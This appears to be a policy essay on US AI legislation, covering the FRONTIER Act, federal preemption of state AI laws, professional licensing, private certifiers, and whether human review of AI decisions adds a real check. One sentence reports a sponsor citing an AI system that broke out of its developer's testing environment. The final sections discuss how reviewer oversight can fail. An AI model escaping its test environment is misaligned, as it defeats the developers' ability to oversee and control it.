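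In June 2026 two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that separated rules on developing AI models from rules on using them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Doctors, therapists and drivers would have kept their state laws on the use of AI, while federal law would have replaced the rules on models in California, New York and Illinois. The draft also did not directly cover most organisations that only use AI, and PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid the obstacles that had stopped broader bills.

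Opposition did not fade at this point, as would be expected if state model rules had been safe only because incumbents were defending use rules. Labour unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though it would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Safety groups objected as well. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake".

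Unions may not have trusted the line between development and use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. A court might decide that this regulates development, and the state would lose the law.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the part on AI models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, it would stop states from adding their own requirements for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill (Capitol Releases). Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted changes, including a way for whistleblowers to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on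 Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). In September the bill was still before a House committee.

Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, justified the bill by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Her statement appears in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). None of the six sponsors' statements mentions doctors, lawyers or insurers.

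Blocking preemption does not necessarily speed up oversight. The June draft would have made the largest developers hire an outside verifier every six months, while California requires no audits. If unions and safety groups helped delay a federal law, they may have protected weaker rules at the expense of stronger ones. They could reply that lobbyists might weaken a federal bill, as they did SB 53, and that preemption would then stop states from making up for it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were considering a power to block unsafe models, again combined with an override of state AI laws.

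A White House proposal to preempt state AI laws would give incumbents a reason to rejoin the fight over AI rules. The framework would stop states from burdening the use of AI for anything that is lawful without AI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Licensing laws might survive that test, because an unlicensed person can't lawfully practise medicine either. A rule requiring a driver in an automated truck looks more vulnerable, since hauling freight is lawful. Truck drivers would therefore have more reason than doctors to oppose the framework, and their opposition would also help protect state rules on AI models.

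### Do use rules crowd out model rules?

Legislatures have limited time and goodwill, so a successful campaign for rules on professional uses of AI could leave too little for rules on the most capable models, or vice versa. The state record doesn't show this happening. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 and passed SB 315 in 2026, both almost without opposition. In 2025 California passed both SB 53 and the doctor-backed law against chatbots that pose as clinicians. New York passed the RAISE Act while its bill on chatbots and licensed professions sat in committee.

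These are large states whose legislators work most of the year and have shown interest in regulating AI. Crowding out is more likely in a state like Texas, whose legislature normally meets for a few months every two years. Unions also have limited staff, and the Teamsters have spent years on truck bills, but they probably would not have spent that time on catastrophic risk otherwise.

The EU put rules on uses and rules on models into one law, the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt mainly with uses. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so in this case a bill about uses became the means of passing rules on models.

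Combining model rules and use rules in one bill can also create more opponents. A model rule like SB 53 binds a handful of companies, while a broad use rule affects every hospital, bank and employer that buys AI. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024, then replaced it with a weaker one before the original took effect. The risk of adding opponents may be why the House sponsors split the FRONTIER Act from their 269-page draft. If so, model rules have the best chance of passing in bills that don't also regulate how professions and their employers use AI.

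### Licences, private certifiers and people who can refuse

Rinehart, who worries about sign-off laws for insurers, sees similar limits on AI in many other jobs. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has imagined a fairer world where everyone has a superintelligent lawyer, and Rinehart replies that a human lawyer would still have to file the motion. The law may require a person to hold the licence, make the final decision, sit at the controls, take responsibility or simply be present. For example, American freight trains need a crew of two, while some European ones run with one, and Rhode Island requires a staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts.

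These rules slow AI down regardless of how dangerous it is, since they protect supermarket checkouts as readily as pharmacies. *Professional Prerogatives* predicted in 2023 that all professions would aggressively fight off AI. Since then, many doctors and lawyers have started using it, and general chatbots have reached the public without their permission.

Lovén objects to what licences certify, arguing that AI now produces competent-looking judgement for almost nothing while the limited number of licence holders still keeps its price high. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 for an hour's work on a will. If software drafts the will and the lawyer needs ten minutes to check it, the work costs $50 at the same hourly rate. If the price stays at $300 because only lawyers may sell wills, the other $250 is economic rent. But Lovén also argues that AI has cut the cost of producing plausible work much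 faster than the cost of checking it. A licence that certified the ability to check would therefore still be worth something.

Defenders of the professions say that professionals provide more than judgement. A lawyer or accountant has expert training, owes the client a duty of care and can refuse to take part. The ability to refuse matters most for the dangers that rules on AI models address. Executives who wanted to use AI to falsify a company's accounts could give the same instruction to a thousand copies of a model at once, but a human auditor who complied would risk losing their career. The auditor is a safeguard only if they have time to notice the fraud and can say no without being fired.

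Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that rules on how AI is used can easily become onerous and that even good ones would not be enough. Ball also thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and be a poor choice for reasons of political economy. The obvious worry, which Stigler raised, is that the regulated companies would come to control the regulator. Ball would instead have the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball would also regulate the company as a whole, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a threshold based on computing power soon goes out of date.

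Competition between certifiers could produce better testing methods, but developers could also choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against that race to the bottom. Licensing boards show that experts with close ties to the people they regulate can be captured as easily as officials. The June federal draft would have used similar private verifiers, but it would have required large developers to hire one and the government to license and oversee the verifiers.

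The protection from lawsuits could draw incumbents into the debate over model rules. If a criminal used a certified company's model to steal $10 million, the victims would have to recover the money from the thief, not the developer. Trial lawyers have fought for the right to sue the makers of driverless cars, and property insurers oppose giving those companies blanket immunity. Both groups would have similar reasons to resist Ball's bargain.

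### Does a human sign-off add a check or a signature?

Suppose that a share e of an AI system's decisions are wrong. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors, but also overturns a share f of the correct decisions by mistake. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

c · e > f · (1 − e)

If 5% of the software's decisions are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, review helps as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than about 2.6% of the correct decisions. If the software improves until only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, that limit falls to about 0.25%. A reviewer who helped last year can therefore make the results worse this year without changing. This calculation treats missed errors and wrong reversals as equally bad. Where a missed error could kill somebody and a wrong reversal would only cause a delay, review is worth keeping for longer.

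Experiments outside medicine suggest that this is a practical problem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants given GPT-4 for a problem designed to mislead it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. These experiments used older models, and few of them put the reviewer's professional licence at risk. But lawyers do risk their licences, and many have still filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented.

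A legislature can test whether reviewers are checking the decisions they approve. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and record whether the screener notices. An insurer or a law firm could similarly plant known errors among the decisions its staff review, and a sign-off rule could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of them. California's law on insurance denials has no such test.

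Even a well-designed test of whether reviewers catch planted errors has a limit with the most capable models. People can plant only the errors they know how to make, and a model that is better than its reviewers may make mistakes that none of them would recognise. Tests before release also need people who know what to look for, and SB 53 lets the developer choose those tests.
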